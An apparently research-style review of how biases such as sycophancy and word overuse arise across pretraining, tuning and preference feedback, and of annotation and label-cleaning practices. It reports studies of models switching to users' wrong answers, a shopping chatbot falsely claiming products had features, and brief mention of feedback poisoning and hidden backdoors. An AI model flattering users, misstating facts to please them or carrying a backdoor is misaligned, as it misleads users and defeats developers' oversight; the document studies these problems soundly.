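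In 2016, hostile users got Microsoft's public chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. However, Tay was not an instruction-tuned model, and some of its worst messages repeated what users had told it to say. The GPT-4o update shows that user feedback can contribute to a bias in a widely used product, but OpenAI did not blame hostile users for it.

None of the poisoning studies identifies a deployed instruction-tuned model that someone deliberately biased through its feedback, and Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a complete attack of this kind. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because developers rarely publish their feedback data and a successful backdoor would barely change a model's ordinary test scores.

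## Does feedback create these biases or bring out what pretraining put there?

Either feedback or pretraining could lead a finished model to flatter its users or overuse a word. Before receiving any feedback, the base model has already learned from a huge body of human writing, which includes plenty of flattery and bad reasoning.

The simplest test is to compare a tuned model with its base model. If a bias shows up only in the tuned model, it emerged during tuning, but the content of the feedback may not have caused it. Any training that taught the model to answer questions might have brought out the same tendency. To attribute the bias to the feedback, we need evidence that different feedback would have changed it.

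Base models are also hard to test because they often don't answer, which can make them look unbiased. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that the 27-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3 responded to only 19 of 120 items.

### Biases that appear after tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested three families of models for three biases that psychologists have found in people:

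- The decoy effect is a shift toward an option when someone adds a clearly inferior version of it.
- The certainty effect is a preference for sure things. People tend to take a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but favour the $4,000 gamble when the chances fall to 25% and 20%.
- Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. If all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, it does not follow that some diamonds are transparent, but many people accept the argument because the conclusion is true.

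The researchers asked the models questions with and without the feature that sways people. The bias score is the change in how often the model gave the answer that the feature favours, so a rise from 70% to 90% scores 0.20. The table shows each family's score before and after tuning.

| Bias | GPT-3 to text-davinci-003 | T5 to Flan-T5 | Mistral to Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 to 0.67 | 0.09 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
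| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 to 0.21 | −0.03 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 to 0.65 | 0.03 to 0.39 | 0.05 to 0.31 |
| Decoy favouring the cheaper product | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.15 to 0.20 | −0.05 to −0.03 |
| Decoy favouring the dearer product | −0.15 to −0.02 | 0.02 to −0.18 | 0.03 to 0.24 |

The certainty effect and belief bias were stronger after tuning in all three model families, while the decoy results were mixed. Text-davinci-002, which the researchers treat as instruction-tuned without RLHF, scored 0.24 for the certainty effect, and text-davinci-003 scored 0.67. RLHF may have added to the bias, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

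The researchers let the tuned models write their answers, but for the base models they calculated which possible answer was most probable. When they showed the base version of Mistral some unrelated example choices before the question, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its certainty bias score rose from 0.03 to 0.31. The tuned version scored about the same without examples, but higher with them. Mistral may therefore have had this bias before tuning. The other base models' scores stayed low.

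### Swapping the tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether different instruction examples lead to different biases. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two datasets, Flan and Tulu-2. Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks, and Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and an assistant. They tuned each base model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples.

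They then scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases, mostly by asking them to make decisions as a manager. In a test of anchoring, for example, the model had to decide what share of some equipment to allocate to a project. In one version, they first asked whether the share should be more than 74%.

Changing only the random seed could reverse a bias. The three OLMo models tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Comparing a single base model with its tuned version therefore gives weak evidence about any one bias. Averages over three runs were more useful, and correlated with the scores of the original tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

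To compare overall patterns, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a position in space and measured the distances between models. Models built on different base models were on average 12% further apart than models built on the same one, while the difference for tuning data was only 4%. They also calculated a silhouette score, which is near 1 for tight, separate groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Grouping by base model scored 0.104. Grouping by tuning data scored 0.028, not much better than the 0.014 for random groups.

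The base model mattered more, but the groups still overlapped heavily (a score of 0.104). The same pattern appeared in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral tuned by other developers. Comparing scores for individual scenarios also showed a small but statistically significant effect of tuning data.

The results for belief bias with valid arguments show how both stages can matter. The scores after tuning are averages over three seeds.

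| Base model | Before tuning | After Flan | After Tulu-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.04 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| T5-11B | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Neither base model showed much bias. Tuning moved them in opposite directions, and the choice of dataset made little difference. (The original Flan-T5, whose makers used far more data, scored 0.50.)

This is why the two papers don't contradict each other. The swap helps explain why tuned models differ from one another, while the 2023 comparison shows how tuned models differ from their base models. If Flan and Tulu-2 both strengthened a bias by the same amount, grouping the models by dataset would not reveal the increase.

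Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. However, T5 and OLMo also differ in size and architecture, and *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, lists architecture as a separate cause of biases that depend on the order of information. The experiment also covered only supervised tuning, without preference labels, and did not test sycophancy, so it can't show whether annotators' tastes make models flattering or wordy.

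### Following biases through training

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy more directly. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong guess, an irrelevant fact or a fake earlier answer from the model. They counted how often a model that got the plain question right switched to the answer the cue favoured.

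In four of five model families, the base model switched less than 5% as many times as the tuned model. These counts can exaggerate the gap, because a model that answers fewer questions correctly has fewer correct answers to switch from. For OLMo-2, Gupta and colleagues also report how often the model switched on questions it had answered correctly. The rate was 5.3% for the base model and 57.7% after supervised tuning, so the largest jump came before any preference training. In Blank and colleagues' test of Olmo 3, preference training then made a similar problem worse.

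The base models might have had a tendency to follow cues, such as a user's suggested answer, without showing it, so Gupta and colleagues checked whether a base model's internal activity could predict on which questions its tuned version would follow the cue. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored 0.70 when a user suggested an answer and 0.54 without the suggestion. For five other cues, the average was 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it. The base models' internal activity apparently reflected a user's suggestion, but most of the susceptibility developed later.

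The exception was Qwen2.5, whose base model switched more often than its tuned version. Its developers had used earlier tuned Qwen models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues could not test whether this caused the difference, but even a base model can contain traces of earlier feedback when trained on such data.

In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tracked another kind of bias, the habit of giving the same answer when many would do, through the training of Olmo 3 7B. They made 4,442 requests for a random choice, 30 times each, then placed each request in 30 everyday situations. After supervised tuning, the model always named the monarch when asked for a random popular butterfly, and still did so in 93% of the everyday situations, such as choosing one for a birthday invitation. It chose 42 as a random number 73%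 of the time, but in only 13% of the everyday situations, such as picking a raffle ticket.

The base model already had strong favourites that survived this rewording for 9.8% of requests, and that share rose only to 12.6% by the end of training. The share with favourites that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 25.0% after supervised tuning and to 38.9% by the end. The increase from 25.0% to 38.9% is not good evidence that annotators cause these favourites, because much of Olmo 3's DPO data came from a large model and a tiny one, and the final stage used rewards that a program can check.

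Surviving rewording does not prove that an answer came from pretraining. Even among the favourite answers that best survived rewording, the tuned model's answer matched the base model's only 62% of the time, compared with 21% among those that survived it least. Vo and colleagues could trace only a few favourites to a particular instruction example.

Some of the change at supervised tuning may come from the model learning to answer at all. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that a larger Olmo model gave the most common answer among language models 23% of the time before supervised tuning and 54% afterwards. When the researchers read the probabilities directly, which doesn't require the model to produce an answer, the leading answer's share rose only from 44% to 58%.

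### What feedback adds

The clearest evidence that feedback can create a bias comes from experiments that change only the labels, such as Ferrara and colleagues' test with signatures and Blank and colleagues' swap of preferred and rejected answers.

Still, the base model affects what a reward model learns from its labels, because developers usually build reward models from language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model from Llama and another from Gemma on identical labels. Both then scored possible one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version ranked words about achievement and independence relatively higher, while the Gemma version favored words about relationships. The underlying pretrained models differed in the same way.

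With 77,000 preference pairs, this gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. About 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not the difference between either of them and Qwen. In the ideal formula for RLHF, the base model can therefore influence both the starting probabilities and the reward.

Tuning can also weaken a bias. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) reworded survey questions in ways known to sway people, such as starting with "Wouldn't you agree". The chat versions of Llama 2, which had been through instruction tuning and RLHF, generally reacted less to these changes than the base versions. But they reacted more to typos and scrambled letters, which don't normally change people's answers. Where both versions reacted significantly, the chat models' reactions were 81%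 larger on average. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites work in which intuitive biases found in earlier GPT models were weaker or absent in ChatGPT.

### Why do models overuse "delve"?

Some words, including "delve" and "intricate", became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT appeared. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 such words and looked for a cause. The words were much rarer in news, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, which makes pretraining data an unlikely explanation. Juzek and Ward also found no evidence for a popular theory that the words came from annotators' varieties of English, such as Nigerian English. Their experiment on whether people preferred the words was inconclusive.

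Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue almost 10,000 abstracts. The verb "underscore" appeared 4.3 times per million words in the base model's text and 124.9 times in the tuned model's.

Juzek and Ward also recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 52.4% of about 4,000 choices favoured the abstract with more of the words that the tuned model overused. This fits the idea that annotators slightly prefer such words, but the preference seems too small to explain the increase on its own. In the ideal formula, turning a 52.4% preference into a 29-fold increase would take an optimization pressure of about k = 35. Participants also tended to reject abstracts containing "nuanced",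 the word whose use had grown the most. A reward model could exaggerate a small preference, as Singhal and colleagues found with length, but Juzek and Ward did not train one.

Their comparison also can't separate preference training from supervised tuning, because the tuned Llama had undergone both. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that the style AI-text detectors recognise was generally strongest after supervised tuning, and that later stages added to it in some kinds of writing, such as news. This finding weakens the case for blaming preference labels alone.

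The evidence is similarly unclear for the construction "not X but Y". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) calls RLHF probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges inferring this without comparing base and tuned models. *Not X, but When* (2026) counted a Mandarin version of the construction. Commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human writing. Ten of twelve open models used it less than 0.5 times, and the twelve included models trained with supervised tuning and DPO. Those training stages don't produce the habit by themselves, so the cause may lie in commercial developers' particular data.

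### Which stage is responsible?

| Bias | Most likely source | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A model's particular mix of decision biases | The base model, with tuning bringing them out | Few base models and no preference training |
| Favourite answers that survive rewording | Mostly pretraining | Stage-by-stage results from one model |
| Favourite answers tied to one wording | Supervised tuning and later stages | Base models may not answer properly |
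| Following misleading cues | Supervised tuning | The Qwen exception |
| Giving in to objections | Supervised tuning, then preference data | The effect depends on who wrote the answers |
| Overused words | A stage after pretraining | No experiment has separated the stages |

To settle the open cases, researchers could combine Itzhak and colleagues' swap with changes to the preference labels. They would start with four base models whose pretraining data predate chatbots and tune each on two sets of instruction examples with three random seeds, for a total of 24 models. Itzhak and colleagues' runs took five to ten days each on four graphics processors, so this would be a large project, but it wouldn't require a major company's budget.

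The researchers would then train four versions of each model on the same prompts and pairs of answers, changing only the labels. The first version would be trained on the annotators' original labels, the second on those labels reversed, and the third on random labels. The fourth would be trained on the original labels, reweighted so that answers with the suspected trait, such as agreement or the word "delve", won exactly half the time. The researchers would test all the models, including the base models, in the same way, using several wordings of each question.

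If a trait grew with the original labels but not with the reweighted ones, annotators' preferences would be the cause. If it grew equally with all four sets, the cause would have to be something else in preference training. If the trait was already common before this stage, that would suggest supervised tuning or pretraining produced it, and comparing the base models and the two sets of instruction examples would help show which. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with a separate reward model, because DPO alone would not show whether a reward model had exaggerated a slight preference.

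## Which annotation practices reduce these biases?

Labels may explain only part of a bias, but of all its causes, they are the easiest for a developer to change, by choosing who judges the answers, what to ask them and how long to give them. Researchers have rarely tested a practice by training one model with it and another without it, then comparing the models' biases. More often they have measured agreement between annotators or a reward model's score on a benchmark. A practice can improve both without making the finished model less biased.

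### Choosing and training annotators

Developers screen annotators mainly to keep out people who are careless or who overlook harmful content. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT had four parts, according to Ouyang and colleagues:

- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI checked how often they agreed with its researchers.
- They ranked several answers to a prompt, and OpenAI compared their rankings with the researchers' rankings.
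- They wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups but could not legally hire people by demographic traits.

The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on the first two parts and 6 out of 7 on the third.

Screening annotators is common, but OpenAI did not test whether it makes a model less biased. Its unscreened annotators agreed with one another at least as well as its screened ones did, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. Screening may still be useful, since OpenAI used it to select people who were sensitive to harm. But hiring people who agree with the researchers can also build the researchers' tastes into the labels.

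Hiring annotators by personal traits looks even less promising. These traits barely predicted inconsistency, so Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that a developer can't simply screen out inconsistent people in advance, which means someone has to review annotators' judgments to find them.

The evidence for training annotators is slightly better. In a Google DeepMind trial, people became better at checking facts with practice (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). NVIDIA required annotators to pass a training course and trial assignments before they could work on its original HelpSteer dataset.

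Recruiting annotators more widely counters the tastes and blind spots that a narrow group shares. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset for which NVIDIA used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Fluent speakers judged answers in 13 languages besides English, so they could notice problems that someone who speaks only English would miss. However, the researchers did not test whether the resulting models favoured any region's views less. A wider group will also disagree more for good reasons, and averaging its labels hides that disagreement.

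Ratings can also vary with the firm that supplies the annotators. For the HelpSteer3 dataset, Scale AI's annotators mostly expressed clear preferences, while those from a second firm, Translated, more often rated answers as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suspect that the firms trained their annotators differently, or that Translated's prompts were easier.

Better pay and shorter shifts should reduce hurried judgments. Anthropic had a better experience with hourly pay, but this is weak evidence because it involved a different group of workers. When OpenAI surveyed its annotators, 17 of the 19 who replied said their pay was fair and 6 found the work repetitive, but the survey did not connect these answers to label quality. A proper test would randomly assign annotators to different pay rates or shift lengths.

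### Guidelines that rank competing aims

Ranking the aims can keep annotators from applying conflicting standards. For InstructGPT's final evaluation, OpenAI told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, unless one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, annotators had to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

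Rules like these require little beyond the researchers' time. The best evidence for them comes from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). The team clarified its guidelines during the project, for example on how to score an answer to an unclear request. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the team also began keeping only the three most similar scores for each answer and removed annotators who often disagreed with others, so we can't tell how much the clearer guidelines helped.

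Annotation guidelines can also create a bias, as OpenAI's instruction to reward humility may have done. Ranking the aims in the guidelines makes labels more consistent with the developer's priorities, even if those priorities are poor.

### Separate scores

An annotator who gives one overall score may let a polished style make up for a false claim. Separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and style should make this less likely. For HelpSteer2, annotators scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model trained to predict verbosity separately can more easily distinguish it from quality.

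The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness was only 0.06 in HelpSteer2, compared with 0.26 in the original HelpSteer. That is encouraging, but HelpSteer2's answers also came from better models, which may explain some of the drop. The correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.94, which could mean that annotators cared a lot about accuracy or that they gave nearly the same score to both questions.

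The extra scores did not improve the reward model in a later test. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one model on all five scores, which got 92.4% on RewardBench, and another on helpfulness alone, which got 93.0%. RewardBench doesn't test for length bias, so separate scores might still help with that, but this is unproven and the scores take annotators longer.

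Replacing scores with comparisons is not a clear improvement either. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset in both ways. Two students reached the same verdict on 54% of pairs when it was inferred from their scores, and on 59% when they compared the answers directly. A student's own scores and direct comparison agreed only 60% of the time, so the two formats seem to measure somewhat different things.

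### "Tie", "both bad" and "can't tell"

A "tie" option lets annotators say that neither answer is better instead of guessing. When Dsouza and Kovatchev gave students this option, the students chose it in 20% of their judgments.

NVIDIA did not allow ties in HelpSteer2-Preference because it wanted annotators to look harder for small differences. This partly worked, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had received the same helpfulness score. The team later dropped the 22% of pairs whose average preference was close to zero. OpenAI instead encouraged annotators to use ties when ranking InstructGPT's answers, then left the tied pairs out of training.

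Whether to allow ties depends on how many people judge each pair. With three or more annotators, forced guesses will often conflict, and the developer can remove those pairs. With only one, the developer can't tell a guess from a real preference, so allowing ties is safer.

A "both bad" option is for pairs like the two burglary plans, where neither answer should be preferred. NVIDIA let annotators reject both answers, and for HelpSteer3 it removed every pair that even one annotator had rejected. Removing these pairs keeps out misleading labels, but the model still gets no example of a better response. A developer could have someone write one and add it as the preferred answer.

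A "can't tell" option is for annotators who lack the knowledge to judge. In Jain and colleagues' trial, people could say they were unable to assess a claim confidently. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding "I don't know" greatly changed the distribution of answers. Annotators may use this option to avoid difficult work. None of these projects tested whether the extra options make a finished model less biased.

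### Several annotators for each comparison

Having more annotators label each comparison reduces random errors, but not errors caused by misconceptions the annotators share. If each annotator independently gets 16% of comparisons wrong, a majority of three will be wrong 7% of the time and a majority of five 3%.

For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA started with three annotators for each answer and added two more when their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. This averaged 3.41 annotators per answer and cost much less than using five every time. NVIDIA and its supplier still discarded about half of the annotations they collected.

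A reward model based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2, compared with 66.1% when trained on the original HelpSteer and 73.9% on Anthropic's dataset. The original HelpSteer had only one annotator per answer, but the datasets also differed in their prompts and answers, so the gain did not necessarily come from the extra annotators.

In HelpSteer2-Preference, agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. It rose to 0.878 after they also removed near-ties. This increase is weak evidence of the annotators' skill. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce perfect agreement.

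Developers can record disagreement by keeping every annotator's label. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3* page shows that the public dataset includes the scores and reasons of up to three annotators for each pair. This is more useful than a majority vote alone. However, NVIDIA removed the outliers first, so the data still understate how much people disagreed.

### Repeated comparisons and swapped answers

Overlap shows whether people agree with one another, but not whether they would give the same label again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small set of items without telling annotators, rewording some and changing the order of others, because people in earlier datasets often scored the same answer differently. They don't say how many repeats a project needs. Repeating items takes little extra effort, although each repeat uses a judgment that could have gone to a new comparison, and annotators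 may remember what they chose.

The order of the answers can matter too. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second answer may have made a stronger impression because people read it last, or that better models may have written more of the second answers. Randomising the order would rule out the second explanation and adds no work. It would also turn a habit of picking the second answer into random error, because the habit would no longer favour any kind of answer.

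### Should the person who wrote a prompt judge the answers?

People who put their own beliefs into a prompt may prefer answers that share them. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes an open question, inspired by John Schulman, about whether someone other than the prompt's writer should judge the answers to avoid sycophancy.

The idea is plausible but a conjecture. An outsider may be less attached to the prompt writer's belief, but may also share it or misunderstand what the writer wanted. Lambert also considers separating the two roles impractical for collecting multi-turn conversations, because the writer has to pick a reply before continuing a live conversation.

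A developer could test the idea by having both the writer and an outsider judge the same pairs of answers, then counting how often each chose the more agreeable one. It could take about 1,100 pairs to reliably detect a gap of 6 percentage points, which is about the largest effect of any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' data.

### Written reasons

Asking annotators for a reason should discourage random clicking and show which standard they used. NVIDIA asked for one or two sentences with each preference, and for longer comments on individual answers. In one example on NVIDIA's page, an annotator complained that a program meant to scramble up to 20 words did not reverse the words or enforce the limit, but the code does both. A reviewer could spot this mistake from the comment but not from a score alone.

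Training on annotators' written reasons did not help. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write a justification before naming the better answer, and it scored 88.1% on RewardBench. A similar model that only named the better answer scored 90.0%. This comparison does not test the main argument for asking annotators for reasons, which is that people judge more carefully when they have to explain themselves. Writing reasons also takes time, and annotators may be tempted to use a chatbot to do it.

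### Experts and time to check facts

Most of these practices can't help an annotator who doesn't know the answer. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA required annotators to have relevant degrees for science and mathematics tasks, and work experience in software engineering for programming tasks. It encouraged them to search the web but did not let them use language models. The best reward model trained on the data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which is harder than RewardBench. The previous best score on RM-Bench was about 70%. The dataset was also larger and more varied than NVIDIA's earlier ones, so the annotators' expertise may account for only part of the improvement.

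Non-specialists in Jain and colleagues' trial fact-checked about 25 sentences an hour without AI help and got 75% right. At that speed, checking a ten-sentence answer would take 24 minutes, compared with the three minutes that Wen and colleagues allowed. Few developers can spend 48 minutes checking both answers in every comparison, but they can do so for a sample.

### AI help for annotators

An AI system can point out problems that a person would miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), annotators who saw a model's criticisms found faults in 78% of model-written answers, compared with 54% without the criticisms. Their average rating of the answers fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

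However, annotators who find more faults do not necessarily judge more accurately. The largest increases were in minor faults and missing content, while annotators found only modestly more inaccuracies. Annotators also edited just 15% of the AI criticisms they used, so they may have accepted some without much thought.

Jain and colleagues measured accuracy directly by having participants check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, for which more careful annotators had already supplied the correct labels. An AI system with a search engine also checked each sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence.

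| Who checked the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI where confident, people elsewhere | 89.3% |
| AI where confident, people with AI-found evidence elsewhere | 91.3% |

Dividing the work between people and the AI helped because, on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people got 71.3% right and the AI got 60.5%.

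Search results and quotations improved people's judgments, but people relied too much on the assistant when it also showed its explanation, confidence and verdict. As people gained experience, the search results and quotations eventually stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of assistance made people less accurate. Developers who use such a tool should keep testing whether it still helps.

### Judging an answer by its consequences

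Some bad advice is only recognizable as bad after someone acts on it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared shopping chatbots trained on ratings that simulated customers gave either right after the conversation or after seeing what happened when they bought something. When one customer wanted a screen with 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two of the products had it, while the one trained on later ratings correctly said that none did.

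As training on immediate ratings continued, customers' satisfaction rose, but the average value of their purchases fell below zero. When training used later ratings, both improved.

Llama 3.1 70B produced the training labels, played the customers and simulated the outcomes, so this was not a trial of human annotators. In a separate study, real users made better choices with the chatbot trained on later ratings and were more satisfied with it. The method suits purchases and bookings, where the outcome is fairly easy to simulate, but would be harder to use for essays or marriage advice.

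### Current practice at OpenAI's contractors

OpenAI already combines several of these practices. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise several answers. Their work includes making ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. The project also separates the two roles in Schulman's question, even for whole conversations, because users write the prompts and contractors judge the answers.

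Having annotators summarise the request first could stop them from rewarding a polished answer to the wrong question. But the practice reduces users' privacy. Although annotators don't see usernames, OpenAI acknowledges that its filter can miss personal details, and some tasks include a summary of the information ChatGPT has stored about the user.

Other contractors review the annotators' work. In his follow-up report, Cox quotes instructions that bar reviewers from using AI or AI detectors, and from telling annotators why they suspect them of using AI, since an explanation would make AI use easier to hide. The ban on AI helps keep the labels human, but enforcing it relies on reviewers' impressions, and an annotator who is wrongly accused may not learn what the evidence was.

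The chatbot ban is consistent with the fact-checking results. A developer can test a tool that shows every annotator the same evidence, but private use of a chatbot hides where a label came from. Cox's reports describe the rules but don't measure how much they changed ChatGPT.

### Can AI judges replace annotators?

Using an AI judge guided by written principles instead of human annotators removes fatigue, haste and sabotage as sources of error. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* did this in 2022 for harmlessness, replacing human labels with a model's comparisons. If the principles change, a developer can relabel all the data without hiring anyone. AI was also more accurate than people overall in Jain and colleagues' trial, although that trial did not use such principles.

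But using one judge for every comparison applies that judge's biases to all of them. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 prefers its own answers. Tests in 2023 also found that answer order affected GPT-4 and Claude far more than it affected NVIDIA's annotators. Judging each pair in both orders can reveal this order effect, but not a preference for a familiar style.

Adding more AI judges may not help much. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models' judgments agreed with one another more than people's did, which may reflect shared biases. The models' judgments matched people's only moderately on which answer was better, and poorly on how much better it was.

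Written principles do not remove these problems and can even add a bias, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' criteria for supportiveness did. AI judges are easiest to justify where experts can check their verdicts, such as on factual questions. For tone, taste and contested values, replacing annotators with an AI mostly substitutes one model's leanings for those of many people. Dividing the work between the AI and human annotators according to the AI's confidence is a better starting point than full replacement, but the evidence for it comes from fact-checking.

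### A protocol for 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer has 25 annotators and wants preference labels for 1,000 pairs of answers. The plan below is untested as a whole, but its numbers follow from what each check needs to detect.

| Part | Comparisons | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by one annotator | 800 | 800 |
| Shared by three annotators, chosen at random | 200 | 600 |
| Repeated for the same annotator, from the 800 | 100 | 100 |
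| Checked by an expert, from the 200 | 100 | 100 |

Each annotator makes 60 judgments, or 4% of the annotators' total, so no one person has much influence. Before starting, they judge 20 practice pairs and discuss them with the researchers, who then fix any unclear guidelines. Nobody judges answers to their own prompts.

For each pair of responses, annotators check accuracy before choosing "A", "B", "about equal", "both bad" or "can't tell". They can search the web but can't use chatbots. On the shared pairs, they also write a sentence explaining each choice so that reviewers can compare their reasons. Only choices of A or B go into training, but the developer keeps every label.

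A program randomly decides which answer appears first. If order doesn't affect people's choices, the first answer should win about 47% to 53% of the time across 1,000 comparisons. A result well outside that range would suggest that order does affect them.

If three annotators each judge the same 200 of the 1,000 pairs, the developer can estimate, to within about 6 percentage points, how often two annotators agree. Having three annotators judge all 1,000 pairs would more than double the number of first judgments, from 1,400 to 3,000, and still wouldn't remove mistakes that the annotators have in common.

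Showing each annotator four earlier pairs again, at least a week later and with the answers swapped, measures how often people change their minds. If they do so 20% of the time, 100 repeats will measure that rate to within 8 percentage points. Four repeats are too few to judge an individual, because an annotator with a 20% rate would change at least two of the four choices 18% of the time. If most changes come from annotators picking the answer shown second both times, the order is probably the cause.

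**Expert checks.** Experts judge 100 of the shared pairs without seeing the annotators' choices. If each annotator independently made mistakes on 16% of pairs, all three would be wrong on fewer than one of these 100 pairs on average. Three or more such pairs would be strong evidence that the mistakes aren't independent. Either the annotators share a misconception or taste, or some pairs are so hard that everyone is guessing. The annotators' written reasons should help show which explanation is right and whether the project needs clearer guidelines or more knowledgeable annotators.

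The annotators' work would take 150 hours at six minutes per judgment. Having experts check 100 pairs would add 80 hours at 48 minutes each, and having them check all 1,000 would take 800 hours. The developer could also have an AI judge label every pair in both orders and compare its verdicts with the experts'. With only 100 expert verdicts, a gap of less than about 11 percentage points between the AI judge's accuracy and the annotators' could easily be chance, so a close result would not justify replacing the annotators.

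## Can bad labels be found and corrected after collection?

Developers often work with labels that someone else collected, so they can't change the annotation guidelines. They can remove or reverse suspect labels, give more weight to reliable annotators, or change the training loss so that wrong labels do less harm. Most of these methods compare a label with other labels, or with the predictions of models trained on other labels, so they are better at catching careless mistakes than misconceptions that many annotators share.

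### Removing or reversing suspect labels

Yeh and colleagues audited Anthropic's dataset by having a committee of reward models vote for or against each label. The audit led to a repair called Source-Aware Cleaning, in which the developer adjusts the dataset according to the votes, for example by dropping pairs with low agreement. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) argues that cleaning should also remove poor prompts and answers, since a correct label adds little when both answers are useless.

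A developer can also train the committee on the dataset itself. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each with the examples in a different order. They calculated each pair's "preference strength" by subtracting the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaging the difference over the ten models. The strength was −5.86 for a pair in which the annotator had preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of sensible advice on studying for a test.

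About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength even though the models had trained on them. Revel and colleagues found much the same with a different reward model. On validation data, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16% of the pairs with the lowest strength, 54% of those with a strength near zero and 96% of those with the highest.

The researchers then reversed the 10% of labels with the lowest strength, trained a new reward model and ran RLHF. GPT-4-turbo compared the resulting model with one trained on the original labels. On 100 harmful prompts, it preferred the new model 66 times and the other model 10 times. On 100 ordinary prompts, each model won 20 times and the rest were ties. Reversing the labels therefore helped with safety, where Anthropic's labels seem least reliable, and made no visible difference to helpfulness.

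In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its answers with a reward model that had not been used in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods. Higher is better, but scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
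|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.0 | 4.1 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.3 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
| Majority of six reward models, reverse | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o alone, remove | 6.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
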